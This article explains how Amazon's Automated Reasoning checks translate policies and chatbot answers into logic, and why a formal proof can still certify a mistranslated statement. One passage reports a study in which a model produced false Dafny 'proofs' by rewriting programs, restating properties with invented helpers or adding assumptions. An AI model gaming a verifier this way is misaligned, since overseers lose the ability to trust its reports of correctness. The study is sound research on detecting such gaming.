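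An and colleagues give nearly the same case as an example of Invalid in their instructions for an LLM judge. That label would be correct only if the policy model also had a rule that eligibility *requires* a year of service. In everyday English, "employees with a year of service get leave" usually implies that others don't, so whoever vets the rules has to make sure they include that restriction.

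The system gives each claim in an answer its own verdict and reports the worst one as the overall result. A Valid verdict covers only the parts of the answer that the LLMs could translate. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the result may be Valid. The system would probably list the fake note as untranslated, so the chatbot's developer has to read that list as well as the verdict.

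### The visitor with $35.40

In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit the park in low season, and the chatbot replies that they don't have enough money.

Without credits, the chatbot's answer is correct. Low-season admission is 75% of $50, or $37.50. A 40% discount brings that to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and 10% tax makes it $35.75, which is 35 cents more than the visitor has.

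Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, so the fee after the discount is $28.125, or $38.125 with the processing fee. Half of that is just over $19, and credits come in blocks of five, so the visitor can use at most 15. These cost $9. The visitor pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, which brings the expense to $32.125. With 10% tax, the total is $35.3375, about 6 cents less than the visitor has.

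Only 15 credits works. Five credits would bring the total to about $39.74 and ten to about $37.54, both more than paying without credits, so it is easy to give up too early. When the researchers tried Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both labeled the chatbot's answer valid. Each calculated the $35.75 correctly, then ruled out credits because of the smaller discount, without calculating the total with credits. Newer models may do better, but an LLM can still skip a case that a solver would check.

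The system's verdict is Satisfiable. In its counterexample, there are three blocks of credits and entry is allowed, while in its other scenario there are no credits and entry is refused.

This verdict is milder than the one a clerk at the gate would give. The visitor asked whether they *can* get in, and they can, so the chatbot's "no" is wrong. Expressing "can" in logic requires a quantifier, to say that some number of credits brings the price within the budget. The policy model has no quantifiers, so it treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, and the conclusion is true for some visitors and false for others. A system that serves only Valid answers would block this one under either verdict.

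The verdict also depends on how the LLM translated the tax rule. In the paper's calculation, the tax applies to what the visitor spends, $9 for credits plus $23.125 in cash. If the park meant to tax the full $38.125 fee, the tax would be $3.8125 and the total with credits $35.9375. The cheapest option would then be to buy the ticket without credits for $35.75, and the solver would return Valid for "not enough", with the same certainty as its original verdict.

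### Sending the verdict back

The system doesn't block an answer. It returns a verdict with supporting detail, and the customer's software can show the answer, have an LLM rewrite it, ask the user a question or pass the case to a person. (For agents that take actions, Amazon has separate products that enforce rules, including Greenlight, which was in preview in December 2026, as Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports.)

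To rewrite a rejected answer, An and colleagues give an LLM the answer, the source text, the question and the feedback. They instruct it to stay consistent with the source and not to add background knowledge. The system then translates and checks the new answer, repeating the process until the verdict is Valid or the attempts run out.

The feedback to the LLM depends on the verdict, and for an Invalid answer it includes the rules that the answer broke. In a mortgage example from AWS, a chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. The solver calculates that the down payment is 8.57% and returns the rule that requires at least 20% down for a conventional mortgage, which is enough for the LLM to correct the answer.

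For a Satisfiable answer, the LLM receives one scenario in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false, and the difference between them is often the missing condition. In the park example, the difference is the credits, so a good revision would tell the visitor that $35.40 is too little without credits but enough with 15 credits. The LLM could instead write only "Without credits, $35.40 is not enough." That answer is Valid, but the visitor might still go home because it doesn't mention that $35.40 is enough with 15 credits.

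Rewriting the answer helps less when the translation failed. If the policy model has no variable for what the user asked about, or has two that overlap in meaning, the LLM can rephrase its answer repeatedly without fixing the problem. An and colleagues found that revising the policy model works better in these cases, so the problem goes back to the people who vetted it. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and a customer waiting for a chatbot will not sit through many rounds.

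## Whether the logic says what people meant

A solver can compare two formulas by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other is false. If no such situation exists, the formulas mean the same thing. A solver can't compare a translated policy with its author's intention this way, because the intention isn't written as a formula. A logician could write one by hand, but then somebody would have to check that the logician had understood the author.

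A checker can therefore certify what follows from a formula, but not that the formula means what the text's writer intended.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose a programmer wants the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* but writes a specification that requires only that the result, *s*, be at least 0. The correct sum satisfies this, but so does a program whose only line is `s := 0;`. Dafny would verify that program, and the proof would be valid, even though the program gives the wrong answer for every *n* above zero.

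Mathematicians can make the same kind of error. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. A faithful version requires one point *x* whose value is at least as large as that of every point *y*. If *y* comes first instead, the statement requires only that each *y* has some *x* whose value is at least as large. This is true of any function, since *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept a proof, and later work could cite the result as if it were the real theorem.

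Such errors are common. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an LLM agent translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two LLM judges agreed that the meaning was right in only 57.7%. People reviewed the rejected translations and confirmed real errors in 23.8% of all the statements, which accounts for most of the gap. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) found a wider gap with a small, older model. 86% of its formulas passed a check that they were neither contradictory nor trivially true, but only 28% matched the meaning of the reference formula.

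A stronger model can make the problem worse if it is free to choose what to prove. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones, each with a property to prove. When the model could write anything that Dafny would accept, it "proved" 98% of the programs in each group. Dafny's checks were correct, but in 57% of the false proofs the model had rewritten the program, in 35% it had restated the property using invented helper functions, and in the rest it had assumed something.

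Lahiri then made the model define the library functions and the permitted inputs before it saw the property, and software stopped it from changing them later. Under these rules, the model reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 118 of the verdicts were right. Most of the remaining errors concerned which inputs a program had to handle. One description, "Return 2^n modulo p", left unclear whether *p* could be negative. In another case, a buggy program returned a list's maximum plus 1. The model had defined Python's `max` by copying the buggy loop, so the proof compared the buggy code with a copy of itself.

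### The park's tax, read another way

The park policy's 10% tax on "the final expense" can be read two ways. If the tax applies to what the visitor spends, the senior with $35.40 can get in by using credits, and the chatbot's answer of "not enough" is Satisfiable. If the tax applies to the full admission fee, the cheapest visit costs $35.75, so the same answer is Valid.

Redundant translation of the answer would not catch a misread tax rule. The LLMs that translate the answer only have to agree that the answer refuses entry to a senior with $35.40 in low season. They would agree under either reading of the tax rule, with a confidence of 3/3, because the rule belongs to the policy model, which the system wrote before the visitor asked anything. If the park taxes only what people spend, the solver has proved a wrong answer, and the visitor goes home because of it.

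Translating the policy several times might reveal that the phrase is ambiguous, but only the park knows which reading it intended. Even single words can be ambiguous. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the example of "positive", which people use to mean "greater than zero" or "zero or more", depending on context.

### What Amazon measured

Amazon's main test used ConditionalQA, a collection of questions whose answers hold only under certain conditions. An, Bayless and colleagues took 377 correct answers and added 186 that the system should not approve. They made most of these by removing a condition, reversing a claim or combining contradictory conditions. Because LLM output varies, they ran all 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the policy models, so the results include mistakes in translating both the rules and the answers.

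In the table, the soundness score is the share of all decisions that do not approve a wrong answer. Recall is the share of correct answers that a method approves, precision is the share of its approvals that are right, and accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are right. The last two rows, added for comparison, are calculated from the mix of answers in the test.

| Method | Soundness score | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
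|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 42.4% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% | 50.2% |
| Three LLM judges, all must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% | 37.4% |
| Approve nothing | 100% | 0% | none | 33.0% |
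| Approve everything | 67.0% | 100% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

With a single translation, Amazon's system did about as well as three LLM judges that used no formal logic. Requiring three translations to agree raised its soundness score and cut its wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut its correct approvals from 317 to 169.

Most of the comparison methods ran on Claude models from 2025, such as Sonnet 4.5. Newer models would probably be better at both judging and translating, so it is hard to guess how the same comparison would turn out in December 2026. The wrong answers were also artificial, made by deleting or negating conditions, and An, Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may not reproduce the mistakes chatbots make in practice.

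### What "99%" means

Cook told Werner Vogels that the product can "verify accuracy by up to 99%". He explained on The Cognitive Revolution that the figure isn't 100% because when several translations agree, they are likely, but not certain, to be right.

The soundness score fits this claim, because fewer than one decision in 100 approved a wrong answer. But of the system's 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18, so fewer than 99% of approved answers were right. Across all its decisions, the system was right about whether an answer deserved approval 42.4% of the time, and nearly all its errors were refusals of correct answers.

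The score also depends on how good the chatbot already is. If 99% of a chatbot's answers were correct, a system that approved everything would score 99%. A more stable measure is the share of wrong answers that the system approved, which was 1.8%. Precision also depends on the chatbot, but in a way that favors Amazon. If 90% of a chatbot's answers were correct and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 98.7% of its approvals would be right.

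An, Bayless and colleagues say their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. They concede that the soundness score rewards a system for abstaining, so they also report recall. They don't consider a refusal a failure, because an LLM can revise the answer or a person can take over.

This is a reasonable defense for a company that runs a chatbot. But for an employee who has just read an approved answer about parental leave, precision is a better guide to how likely that answer is to be wrong. The company also has a problem if 85% of correct answers must be revised or passed to staff, unless the revisions usually succeed.

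### How much revision and vetting help

An, Bayless and colleagues tested revision on policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the policy models. Three rounds raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. The system itself assigned the Valid label, so the increase doesn't show how many of the new approvals were right. On ConditionalQA the gain was smaller, from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten.

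They also had other judges check the revised ConditionalQA answers. Their figures imply that a panel of three LLMs rejected about four in ten of the answers that Amazon's system had approved. But the same kind of panel rejected most of the correct answers in the main test, so many of these rejections may also be mistakes.

In a separate study, they spent several hours vetting a model of Ryanair's refund policy, then tested it on 62 items. Recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the system should have refused only 18 of the items. If it wrongly approved 15% of such items in the long run, it would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of 18. The people who vetted the model had also run some of the tests while vetting it, and held back only about a third.

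The study is more informative about the kinds of mistakes vetting can find. Ryanair's policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The LLM had translated both passages as rules without exceptions, so for those passengers one rule required a refund and the other forbade it. The solver returned Impossible and identified the two conflicting rules.

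The policy also offers a refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late, but it doesn't make clear whether someone who took the delayed flight can claim one. Either reading is consistent with the rest of the policy, so a solver won't find a contradiction, and someone at the airline has to decide which reading applies.

### Getting people to agree

Cook considers the specification the hardest part of the job. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he has spent a lot of his career on shuttle buses between office buildings, trying to get teams to agree on a specification.

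Cook's example is a common security requirement, "all data at rest is encrypted". It leaves open what counts as encryption, including whether a toy cipher from a cereal box would qualify. Data on a disk is at rest, but it's unclear whether the term also covers data that a company keeps circling the world through a network without ever storing it on a disk. The team has to name the storage systems and encryption functions it means, and Cook says this simple requirement takes three or four rounds of refinement.

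People can also disagree after a tool finds a problem. Cook describes showing a suspected bug to three engineers from the same team. One calls it a bug, and the other two insist that it could never happen in practice. Often the only way to settle the argument is to build a working attack.

Cook argues in Amazon Science that the United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988 contradicts itself, because it defines protected works as an author's original intellectual creation but also protects works that need no creative human input. A lawyer might read the second provision as an exception to the first, as with Ryanair's refunds. But a solver can't determine from the text alone which provision takes precedence, so a person has to write that into the logic.

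Rules also change. The US government revises its daily travel allowances every year, so a translation that was accurate last year may be wrong now. Nihill, in *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, quotes Cook as saying that it is "still humans making decisions about what should be true".

### Showing people the corner cases

No tool can read the author's mind, so Cook wants software to show people what their formula implies. The software can work through the formula's structure, pick out unusual cases and describe the results in ordinary language. Someone who doesn't know logic can then object to a result and explain why, and an LLM revises the formula. Before LLMs existed, Cook worked the same way with experts in other fields, going through examples until nobody could find another problem. At that point, he says, "I hope that's what we're trying to prove."

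This would quickly expose the weak summing specification, because any programmer who saw that the program could return 0 for *n* = 3 would object. The tax rule is harder because, for seniors in low season, the two readings disagree only about those with at least $35.34 but less than $35.75. A reviewer could look at dozens of these visitors without seeing one in that range. But if the software had both versions, a solver could immediately find a visitor for whom they give different answers.

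In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) built a system on this idea, independently of Amazon. LLMs write several versions of a rule in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. Software then finds sequences of events that one version allows and another forbids. LLM judges decide which sequences fit the original text, and the LLMs that wrote the versions revise them.

Saha and colleagues tried the system on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. Before any revision, the LLMs' versions agreed in meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a standard benchmark whose entries average nine words. After revision, the system settled on a formula for 107 sections. For 106 of these, human reviewers looked at one sequence of events that the formula prohibited, and in 89 cases they agreed that the sequence broke the law. This is encouraging,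 but a formula can be right about one example and wrong about others. Saha and colleagues also acknowledge that all the LLMs can settle on the same wrong formula.

Saha and colleagues found serious flaws in the data that researchers use to measure translation. In one dataset, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data. Across four datasets, they removed 18 items because the reference formula was wrong, was trivial or changed meaning in the version of temporal logic they used. They removed another 60 because the English was ambiguous about timing. For example, "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there" doesn't make clear whether a robot may visit AP2 before AP1, but the benchmark counted only one reading as correct. When they removed such items from two datasets, their system's scores rose from 87.8% to 96.4% and from 75.8% to 100%. Some of its apparent errors had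 been reasonable readings that the benchmark counted as wrong.

### Other ways to catch a bad translation

Agreement between translations is useful but imperfect evidence that they are right. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each text ten times and grouped the translations by meaning. When one group was much larger than the rest, it was likely to be right. When the translations were spread more evenly, the largest group was unreliable, but one of the two largest usually contained the right translation. This supports asking the user to choose between two readings, as Amazon's system can do.

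In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how well different methods rank right translations above wrong ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The solver's verdict alone scored 0.5, because they chose wrong translations that led to the same verdict as the right one. Agreement among five translations scored 0.863, and an LLM they trained for the task scored 0.961. Both studies have Amazon co-authors who also worked on Automated Reasoning checks. The trained LLM may be a better filter, but its judgment is statistical, so it doesn't extend the solver's guarantee to the translation.

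Another method is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. It scored only 0.578 in the tests by Singh and colleagues, but a check of this kind caught 26 of 31 translation errors in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026). The kinds of errors probably explain much of the difference. In 18 of the 31 cases, the LLM had failed to record a permission or duty properly, and the check caught 17 of those. In the errors it missed, the LLM had dropped a condition or named the wrong object while staying close to the original wording, and a person reading quickly could miss them too.

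Cook's other remedy is to learn from past cases. He told Software Engineering Daily that companies often discover mistakes in their rules when customers object to a chatbot's answers. A company that saves its chats, or its agents' actions, can change a rule and replay them to see which outcomes would differ.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a working version of this. Its software translated an 88-rule policy into Cedar, a language for access rules, and replayed recorded agent runs from a medical benchmark through the resulting rules. These covered more of the policy than an earlier project's hand-written rules, which covered 23 of the 88.

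Replay uses real situations, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. It misses situations that haven't come up yet, and it can't show which outcome is right. If the park changed its tax rule and replayed a year of chats, it might find a few visitors whose answer had changed from yes to no, and someone at the park would have to decide whether those visitors should have got in.
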